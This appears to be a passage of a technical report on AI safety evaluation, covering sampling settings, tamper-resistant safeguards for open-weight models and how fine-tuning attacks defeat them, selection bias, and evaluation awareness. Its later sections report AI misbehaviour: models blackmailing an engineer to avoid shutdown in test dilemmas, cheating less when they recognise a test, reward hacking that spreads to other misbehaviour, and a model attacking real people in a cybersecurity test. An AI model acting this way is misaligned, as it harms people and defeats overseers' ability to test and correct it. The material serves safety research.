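A competent researcher might use any of these set-ups. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since Beyer and colleagues calculate that a success rate of 50% on 150 requests has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is harder to attribute to chance, and its direction is surprising because people often add system prompts to make models safer. It shows that a tester shouldn't assume which version will be safer, though one attack on one model can't show that system prompts generally weaken safety.

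A system prompt can also move a model out of its usable range. Qi and colleagues note that Llama 2's official safety-focused prompt can lower the model's helpfulness score. A developer who tests safety with that prompt and helpfulness without it would be evaluating two different configurations.

### Testing the available settings or locking them

A developer who lets users or hosts choose these settings needs to test the whole range on offer. Fraser and colleagues recommend including extreme combinations, such as the highest temperature with the loosest cut-off. The tests should cover every compressed version the developer releases, and every template and system prompt users can select or remove.

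Four temperatures, three levels of precision, two templates and two system prompts make 48 combinations. Testing each combination with 500 requests and 149 samples per request would take about 3.6 million answers. A tester can reduce this number by starting with a few samples at every combination, then taking many more at the worst ones. Prasad and Pal found that compression and temperature together usually did no more damage than their separate effects would suggest, but a tester should still check the worst combination directly.

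The results should state the number of samples per request, the average, and the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. A person also needs to read answers from the highest temperatures and lowest precisions, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automated judges are unreliable on incoherent text.

A company that hosts its own model can instead lock the settings and limit its safety claim to them. It might say that the model meets its safety limit at temperatures up to 0.7, with 8-bit weights, an uncompressed cache and the standard system prompt. The company's own engineers have to keep to these settings too, since compressing the cache to save memory would take the model outside the tested range. If the weights are public, the developer can publish compressed versions that it has tested, but it can't stop people from making others.

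## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its safeguards have to be in the weights and persist when others retrain them. Researchers call this tamper resistance. No safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a new model without it. The realistic aim is to make removing the safeguard take more data and computing power than an attacker will use.

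*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack as successful when it pushes a measure of harm above a chosen limit, and a defence as successful if reaching that limit takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The protected model must also keep its abilities, learn harmless tasks normally and resist harmful data that the developer never used. The number of steps an attacker needs depends on the learning rate, schedule and other hyperparameters, all of which the attacker chooses.

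### RepNoise: turning harmful content into noise

Refusal training leaves much of a model's harmful knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Representation noising (RepNoise) tries to remove that knowledge by making the model's activations for harmful text look like random noise. Training minimises

ℓ_harmless + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_harmful

The first term is the model's prediction error on harmless text, which training keeps low so that the model stays useful. The second measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The third is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The developer chooses the weights α and β.

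Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful questions and answers, using three learning rates and two amounts of data. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before the attacks | After the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| Trained without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

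The protection had little effect on general knowledge, with the score falling from 46% to 45%. However, the highest learning rate tested was less than three times the lowest. The researchers reported that higher rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, as could harmful questions from a different dataset. They also found the method sensitive to its own hyperparameters.

### TAR: simulating fine-tuning during training

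In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made fine-tuning attacks part of the training. They mainly used their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they measured with WMDP. This benchmark uses questions that stand in for dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

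TAR first pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how uncertain the copy remains when predicting hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model's weights to make such a copy more uncertain.
4. Adjust them to preserve performance on harmless text as well.

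In symbols, with θ as the original weights, training minimises

λ_TR E[ℓ_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain ℓ_retain(θ)

Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of the attack's 64 training steps would take too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, finds the correction that would have helped the attacked copy, and applies it to the original.

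The average E covers only the simulated attacks, so the objective doesn't directly reward surviving any others. For biology, TAR used six simulated attacks, which combined three choices of data with two learning rates, one twice the other. All six used the same optimiser, batch size, schedule and number of steps, and updated every weight. TAR can therefore have the same weakness as adversarial training on images, where a model may resist the attack it was trained on but fail against a slightly different one.

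The safeguard often lasted for hundreds of fine-tuning steps, even though the simulated attacks ran for only 64. But it depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. An early version failed against attacks that fine-tuned the model on two kinds of data in turn. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a related attack to the simulations, the WMDP biology score after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

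### Repeating the tests with five seeds

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models and code that the methods' developers had released. The RepNoise code did not shuffle the training examples, so every attack presented them in the same order. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack with five random seeds, leaving the other settings unchanged.

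At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the unprotected model. The originally reported scores were within the range of the new results, so they were reproducible but unrepresentative. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a standard software library, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

TAR's developers reported that two of their attacks failed completely on WMDP's biology questions and that a third raised the model's score to about 45%. When these three attacks were repeated with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The model had scored about 25% before the attacks, and the model without TAR scored 71%.

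Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software bug that helps explain the difference. A library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed the bug, protection was consistent across data orders for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. They had originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but their revised paper mostly tests 500-step attacks.

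Single-run results are especially misleading here because an attacker can keep trying seeds and use the best result.

### Dependence on unstable early steps

Qi and colleagues also tried a slightly different learning-rate schedule, with smaller updates at the start. The attack then consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge, with almost no extra computation.

Qi and colleagues chose this change after looking at how TAR resisted the original attacks. In the first few training steps, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that these steps changed the weights so much that the damaged model couldn't recover the knowledge. The new schedule started more gently than any of TAR's simulated attacks. It largely removed the rise in loss, which supports their explanation.

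Tamirisa and colleagues had encountered a similar problem while developing TAR. When they trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in later ones. They switched to maximising uncertainty, which remained high throughout the simulated attacks. The later results suggest that, even after this change, the defence still depended on early instability when attackers used other settings.

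Qi and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had removed harmful information. If they had, training on unrelated harmless data should not bring it back. Yet 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR's hazardous-knowledge score also largely recovered after fine-tuning on text from the collection whose knowledge TAR is designed to preserve. Both methods had apparently made the information harder to reach without removing it. However, researchers had selected or written the 100 examples to weaken safeguards, so they were not typical customer data.

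### How an average hid the failures

The original TAR paper summarised its results as an average over 28 fine-tuning attacks. Two of these used LoRA, and both teams found that LoRA largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left the WMDP score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That looks like almost complete protection, even though an attacker who used either of those two attacks would recover most of the knowledge.

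The 28 attacks were also a poor sample of what attackers might do. Twenty of them fine-tuned the model on the same biology data with different hyperparameters. Adding more variations of an attack that fails would lower the average without making the model safer.

The revised paper has the same problem on a smaller scale. It reports an average biology score of 35.2% after 26 attacks, compared with 28.1% before them and 70.5% without TAR. The average would be the same if about four attacks restored all the knowledge and the others restored none. The paper also shows results for individual attacks, which are more useful for judging the worst case.

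### What the protection costs

Tamirisa and colleagues tested two values of λ_TR, the weight on surviving simulated attacks.

| Model | General knowledge | WMDP biology, before attacks | WMDP biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TAR | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered the average score after attacks by 4.7 points but also lowered the general knowledge score by 7.8 points. If a developer required a general knowledge score of at least 60%, only the lower weight could be in the usable range.

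General knowledge was also a poor measure of the safeguard's full effect on the model's performance. Qi and colleagues compared the updated TAR model with the original on a wider set of tests.

| Test | Original | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 4.3% | 18.8% |

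The TAR model often produced nonsense, even when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests on general subjects, so suppressing one kind of hazardous knowledge had weakened the original refusal training. An earlier TAR model had handled harmless biology questions better, but changing the prompt format, without any fine-tuning, raised its WMDP biology score from about 25% to over 45%. The developers traced this to hazardous biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. Removing that text fixed the problem, but the resulting model was the one described above that struggled with basic biology.

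Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to refusal training, with smaller benefits. After fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, however, the rate was 31.4% with TAR and 14.7% without, so the TAR model was less safe for users who never changed the weights.

### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely for settings that defeat safeguards. Their testing framework, TamperBench, covers 21 models with published weights and nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds use harmless data, and the other seven are deliberate attacks. For eight of the nine, they ran 40 trials per model, varying the learning rate over a thousandfold range, as well as the training length, schedule and prompt format. The ninth, which manipulates the model's internal representations at run time, took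 too much computation to search this way.

Researchers scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Even among attacks that largely preserved the model's abilities, every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. Some small models scored lower than larger ones mainly because their answers were less specific or convincing, not because they refused more often.

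Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added safeguards, including TAR and CRL (contrastive representation learning), which groups the activations for harmful prompts together.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 0.88 | 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 18% |

TAR gave some protection but reduced the model's score on knowledge and reasoning by more than half. Some of the drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

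Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83.

All these tests concern refusal. They don't measure the protection a developer might get by filtering hazardous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns it.

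### Tuning the defences

Poor hyperparameters might explain why some defences failed. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, mostly using the settings from the original papers, but some of these settings did not work. One defence had little effect until they raised its learning rate fortyfold. Another made models forget so much over its original 50 epochs that the researchers cut training to 5. Even then, the Llama models' knowledge and reasoning scores fell from about 40% to about 8%.

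They therefore tested whether tuning could improve two of the defences. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning makes it less harmful than it otherwise would. TAR-V is a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. Because the developers of several defences had designed them for weaker attackers, the researchers created a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They then followed the same procedure for each of three 8-billion-parameter models:

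1. Run 40 trials of the weakened attack on the unprotected model and keep the most harmful settings.
2. Run 30 trials of the defence's hyperparameters against that fixed attack and keep those that leave the model least harmful.
3. Search again for the best settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack, this time against the tuned defence.

The third step matters because a defence could learn to resist one fixed attack and fail when the attacker changes a setting. Tuning still helped under the weakened attack:

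| Defence and model | Harm score before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of the six combinations of defence and model. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in score on the knowledge and reasoning test shrank from 14 percentage points to 8.

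Under the full-strength attack, every score was 0.82 or higher, whether or not the researchers had tuned the defence. Booster's 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, which looks excellent in isolation, holds only for an attacker limited to short training and very little harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which defences that train models to tolerate small perturbations become less effective as the share of harmful data grows.

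The researchers tuned the defences only against the weakened attack, so the experiment does not show whether better settings exist for the full-strength one. Tuning against the full-strength attack might find them, but perhaps with a greater loss of ability.

### What partial protection is worth

Rosati and colleagues had warned that a thorough hyperparameter search could defeat RepNoise, and Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that TAR's protection varied under LoRA and at some learning rates outside those they had simulated. Tamirisa's team also argued that developers can repair particular weaknesses by simulating more kinds of attack, as the team did with the two-stage attack. This works only for attacks that developers discover before release, since they can't recall published weights.

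A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker could still reduce accidental damage, such as the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data does to refusal training. Qi and colleagues say this would be real progress, provided developers state clearly what they are claiming. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, CRL lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, although it barely helped against deliberate attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its economics score rose by 5 points and its WMDP biology score by only 2. But they used a learning rate a tenth of the lowest one in TAR's simulated biology attacks, so the result shows that one mild fine-tuning setup is safe but is little evidence about harsher ones.

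A safeguard can also be worthwhile if it only makes an attack harder. Qi and colleagues compare such a safeguard to a safe certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the safe can be opened eventually, and they know from the rating how much protection they are getting. A model's developer could likewise claim that a safeguard survives 500 steps of specified kinds of fine-tuning.

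The comparison with safes is less favourable to models in one respect. Opening one safe doesn't open others of the same design, but once one person has removed a model's safeguard, they can share the altered weights, and nobody else has to repeat the work. Removing a safeguard may also take less training than developers report. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best methods withstood only several hundred in independent tests.

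## Keeping the tests used for tuning apart from the final tests

A developer who tries many settings needs a test to choose between them. If the developer then reports the chosen setting's score on that same test, the system usually looks safer than it is. This error is called selection bias. Developers can also inflate a score by training the system on material that resembles the test, or by repeatedly revising a method after seeing its test results.

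The usual protection is to divide the test material into a tuning set and a held-out test. Developers choose settings with the tuning set and don't use the held-out test until the final measurement.

### Why the best of many scores looks too good

Suppose a developer tests k settings that are all equally safe, with a true attack success rate of p. Each measured score equals p plus a random error, and the developer keeps the setting with the lowest score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal with standard error s, the expected best score is

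p − s × m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For a test with n prompts and one answer to each,

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of 10% and 200 prompts, s is about 2.1 percentage points.

| Settings tested | m_k | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.7% |

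After a sweep of 40 settings, the developer would expect to report about half the true rate. The normal approximation slightly exaggerates the effect, and an exact calculation gives an expected reported rate of 5.7%. If the company's limit is 5%, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 40 settings will pass, even though the true rate is above the limit for all of them.

Using 800 prompts instead of 200 would halve s and raise the expected best score to 7.7%. Testing the winner on new prompts removes the bias completely, because the errors in that test are independent of the developer's choice of setting. The winner would then score 10% on average.

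Settings are rarely all equally safe, so part of the best-scoring setting's lead is usually real. If the true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as s, the best of 40 settings would score about 3.5% on average and have a true rate of about 6.8%. Tuning would have made the system safer, but by only half as much as the score suggests.

Most sweeps test every setting on the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks to s√(1 − ρ) × m_k. At ρ = 0.5, it falls from 4.6 points to 3.2 in the example with 40 equally safe settings. But shared prompts don't make the scores more accurate, because if the 200 prompts happen to be easy to refuse, all 40 scores will be too low.

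Every model whose score influenced the choice counts towards k, including repeated seeds and versions saved during training. Versions from the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 of them add less bias than 20 separate runs. The bias can be very small, as it was when Rice and colleagues chose a stopping point for adversarial training.

Kim and colleagues appear to have tuned their fine-tuning settings on the same 520 requests on which they reported a fall from 15.96% to 4.62%. Even if they had chosen among 100 equally safe settings, the formula gives a bias of only two or three percentage points, so most of the fall must be real. It is much less certain that the true rate is below 5%.

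### Tuning that makes the system worse

Too much tuning can make a system worse as well as inflate its score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with a simple classifier and 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. They adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the error estimated by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

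The estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the search was fitting chance features of the 64 examples. Overoptimisation in RLHF follows the same pattern, with a reward model in place of the small sample.

Cawley and Talbot then measured the bias on 13 standard datasets. In one procedure, they chose the hyperparameters once using all the data, including examples that would later serve as test data. In the other, they chose them again for each training split, without using that split's test data. Four of the datasets gave these error rates:

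| Dataset | Chosen once, on all the data | Chosen again for each split | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 |
| Thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 |
| Titanic | 22.17% | 22.49% | 0.32 |
| Twonorm | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 |

The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The differences can be larger than those between algorithms, even though they look small. When the researchers compared three algorithms without this bias, the best and worst differed by only 0.22 points on the breast cancer data.

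Another common shortcut was to tune on the first five splits and use the median settings for every split. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to only one of three algorithms, that algorithm appeared significantly better than the others, although fair tuning had shown no significant difference. Applying the shortcut to all three was still unfair, because it helped some algorithms more than others. In another experiment, it hid the poor performance of an algorithm whose tuning was very noisy.

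They recommend treating tuning as part of training and repeating both from the beginning for each split. The result measures the whole procedure, including its tendency to pick settings that scored well by chance. A developer who will retune a safety method for every new model needs this result more than the score of one tuned model.

### A method needs a rule for choosing its settings

A held-out test can also show that a developer has no reliable way to find the safe range. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied a similar problem in image recognition in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Domain generalisation methods use images from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, to train a model that is meant to work on a new source, such as cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that such a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its hyperparameters without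 data from the new source.

They tried 20 random settings for each of nine methods and chose the best in three ways. The differences were largest on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the relationship between image and label changes from source to source. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every source.

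| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training source at a time, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the new source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM appears almost 12 points better than ordinary training when settings are chosen using images from the new source, but no better when they are chosen using only the images a real user would have. The researchers tried some settings that worked well for IRM, but could not identify them from the training sources.

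The same can happen with a safety method. Even a wide safe range is of little help before release if developers can find it only by testing against the requests or attacks that occur in use. A sweep that reports only the width of the range would not show this problem.

Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Averaged over all seven datasets, choosing settings with images from the new source raised accuracy by 1.9 points for ordinary training and 3.2 points for IRM. That difference was still enough to move IRM from slightly behind ordinary training to slightly ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers clearly label any result that used test data to choose settings.

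### Revising a method after seeing its results

Developers often run a sweep, study the failures, change the method and test again. Someone who tries five variants in each of eight rounds has run 40 trials, but a paper that describes only the last round will report five.

A developer who reads individual test failures can make the results look too good much faster than one who only chooses between settings. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 test requests, and the developer adds training examples that correct those 20. The failure rate on the test falls from 10% to 0% after one revision, while the failure rate on new requests may hardly change. The formula for selection bias doesn't reveal this problem, because the developer has tested only two models.

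One protection is to limit what developers learn from the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the new source and did not let researchers use it to decide when to stop training. They also mention a technique from differential privacy, in which the tester adds random noise to each score before reporting it. Developers can still see large improvements, but they learn less about the chance features of a particular test set.

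There is good evidence that reusing a test can do little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which the field had used intensively for almost a decade, and retested a broad range of models. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Gains that came from overfitting to the old tests should have shrunk on the new ones, but each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

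Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the final ranking uses another part. Across more than a hundred competitions, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible scores.

These findings carry over only partly to safety tests, mainly because safety tests are much smaller. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, so at an accuracy of 75% the standard error is about 0.2 points, and choosing the best of 40 equally good models raises the measured accuracy by only about 0.4 points. According to Beyer and colleagues, common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If 40 equally unsafe settings each have a true attack success rate of 10%, and each is tested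 on 40 prompts with independent errors, there is a 45% chance that at least one will score 0%.

Beyer and colleagues point out that many studies also don't explain how they selected their prompts. A researcher who tries several subsets of prompts and reports the most favourable one has made another choice that readers can't see.

A stable ranking of models is also less reassuring for safety than for image classification. Someone choosing an image classifier mainly needs to know which one is best, and the old tests still showed that. But a safety claim is usually that harm is below a fixed limit. A model could meet a 5% limit on familiar requests, exceed it on slightly harder ones, and still be the safest model available.

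### Training on cases like the test

A developer can keep every test prompt out of the training data and still train too closely to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could do something seriously wrong to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases.

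The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful option. They then improved the responses by adding the ethical reasons for the choice. Finally, they tried data in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
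| Similar dilemmas, reasons explained | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, reasons explained | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on these scores, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

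A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

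Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on such cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known way of getting around refusals, because the test then covers most of the problem.

The researchers had used the dilemma tests to compare many versions of their datasets, so these tests were not a fully independent measure of the advice data either. Selection bias could not plausibly explain a fall from 22% to about 1%, but it could affect the choice between versions at 1% and 2%. The audit is therefore more useful evidence that the improvement extends beyond the tests.

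A test can also resemble the training data just by sharing its format. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations improved behaviour in the dilemma tests, even though the model never needed the tools.

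Anthropic reported a similar gap in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts made them behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. A held-out test containing only new chat prompts would have missed this misbehaviour.

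### Models that recognise tests

Held-out tests work only if the model behaves in them as it would in deployment. New prompts can't guarantee this if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Researchers have observed a wide range of models suspecting that they are being tested. This suspicion may not change what a model does, so Anthropic looked for signs that it had affected the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2 and several earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the safety document released with the model.

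| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Nobody can correct an attack success rate with these figures alone.

Experiments that change what the model knows about the test are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it did so in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work tentative and deliberately picked the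 change most likely to have an effect, so the result shows that a large effect is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

Models can also do worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they studied. They used OpenAI's tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks.

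Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly explaining the test's purpose raised its score substantially, and a wrong explanation lowered it substantially. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model may therefore pass a test because it understands what the tester wants, or fail one because it misunderstands.

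Tuning can make this problem worse. Suppose two training settings produce models that cheat equally often in real use, but one model recognises tests and cheats less during them. A developer who chooses by test score will pick that model. If the held-out test is just as easy to recognise, the model will score better there too, and the choice will seem right.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the incident, it often reasoned that such people were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations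 where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

Testers can compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring covers the situations that matter, but it too is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

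### A protocol for separating tuning from testing

A developer who wants a credible final score can take these steps:

1. Before tuning, set aside a final test that differs in kind from the tuning set.
2. Write down the rule for choosing settings, including the stopping point.
3. Record every trial, including those that failed or that nobody plans to publish.
4. Choose the settings, fix the model and run the final test once.
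5. Report the result, the number of trials and the rule.
6. Have people who did not tune the system audit it with tests of their own.

A random split is often inadequate for the first step. Beyer and colleagues note that the prompts in widely used safety sets are highly repetitive, so a random test half would closely resemble the tuning half. Holding out whole categories of request, languages or types of attack is better. If the model will act as an agent, the final test should include agentic tasks. The test should also use attacks as strong as those covered by the safety claim. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weakened attack, and on one model it looked excellent against that attack but failed against the full-strength version.

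The final test also has to stay private. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the training data could not have included descriptions of it. Developers of later models can't assume that their training data excludes any published test.

If test prompts are scarce, the final test should usually get the larger share. Tuning on too few prompts may lead the developer to choose a slightly worse setting, but a small final test may be too imprecise to support the safety claim at all. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests in the final test. With 200 requests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 5.8%, so the developer can't claim that the rate is below 5%. With 800, the limit is about 4.2%.

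The rule to run the final test only once is the hardest to keep, because a team whose model fails will want to fix it and try again. A model with a true attack success rate of 6% has a 34% chance of passing a 200-request test with a limit of 5%. If the team tests five new versions with the same true rate, each on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The team should still fix the model, but it then has to treat the old final test as part of the tuning set, write a new final test and disclose the earlier failure.

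Disclosing the number of trials lets readers estimate the selection bias. This disclosure matters most when a developer has no separate final test, because readers then have no other way to judge how much of the result is luck.

An outside audit can catch mistakes that the whole tuning team shares, such as using a test that covers only chat. How much it adds depends on what the auditors can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe these limits unusually clearly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

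This kind of review can reveal weak arguments in a developer's report, but not trials that the report leaves out. Auditors need the full record of trials to check for selection bias. To check the final score, they also need access to the model and enough time to run tests the developer has never seen.

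## Testing with attacks tuned as carefully as the defence

The settings for testing a defence include the type of attack, how long it may search, the number of restarts and their seeds, the maximum length of the model's answers, and the judge. A team that tunes a defence for months and then tests it with an attack at its default settings will usually overestimate the defence's safety.

The type of attack alone can decide the result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that blocks prompts containing very improbable text. The filter blocked all 100 harmful prompts that ended in optimised gibberish and none of the 100 that used fluent sentences. In *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), two automated attacks could each draw up to 100 answers per request from the same open model. One succeeded on 97% of requests and the other on none.

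A small mistake in the attack can also make a defence look good. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling blank spaces in the text could lower one attack's success rate by 28%. The software gives no error message when this happens, so the model simply appears safer to the tester.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

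Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven hid the gradient, intentionally or not. Some included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, or used a chain of calculations so long that the gradient became almost zero or enormous. The researchers adapted their attacks to each mechanism, for example by approximating the missing gradient or averaging over the randomness. These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

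Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient. Under attack, the adversarially trained model still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

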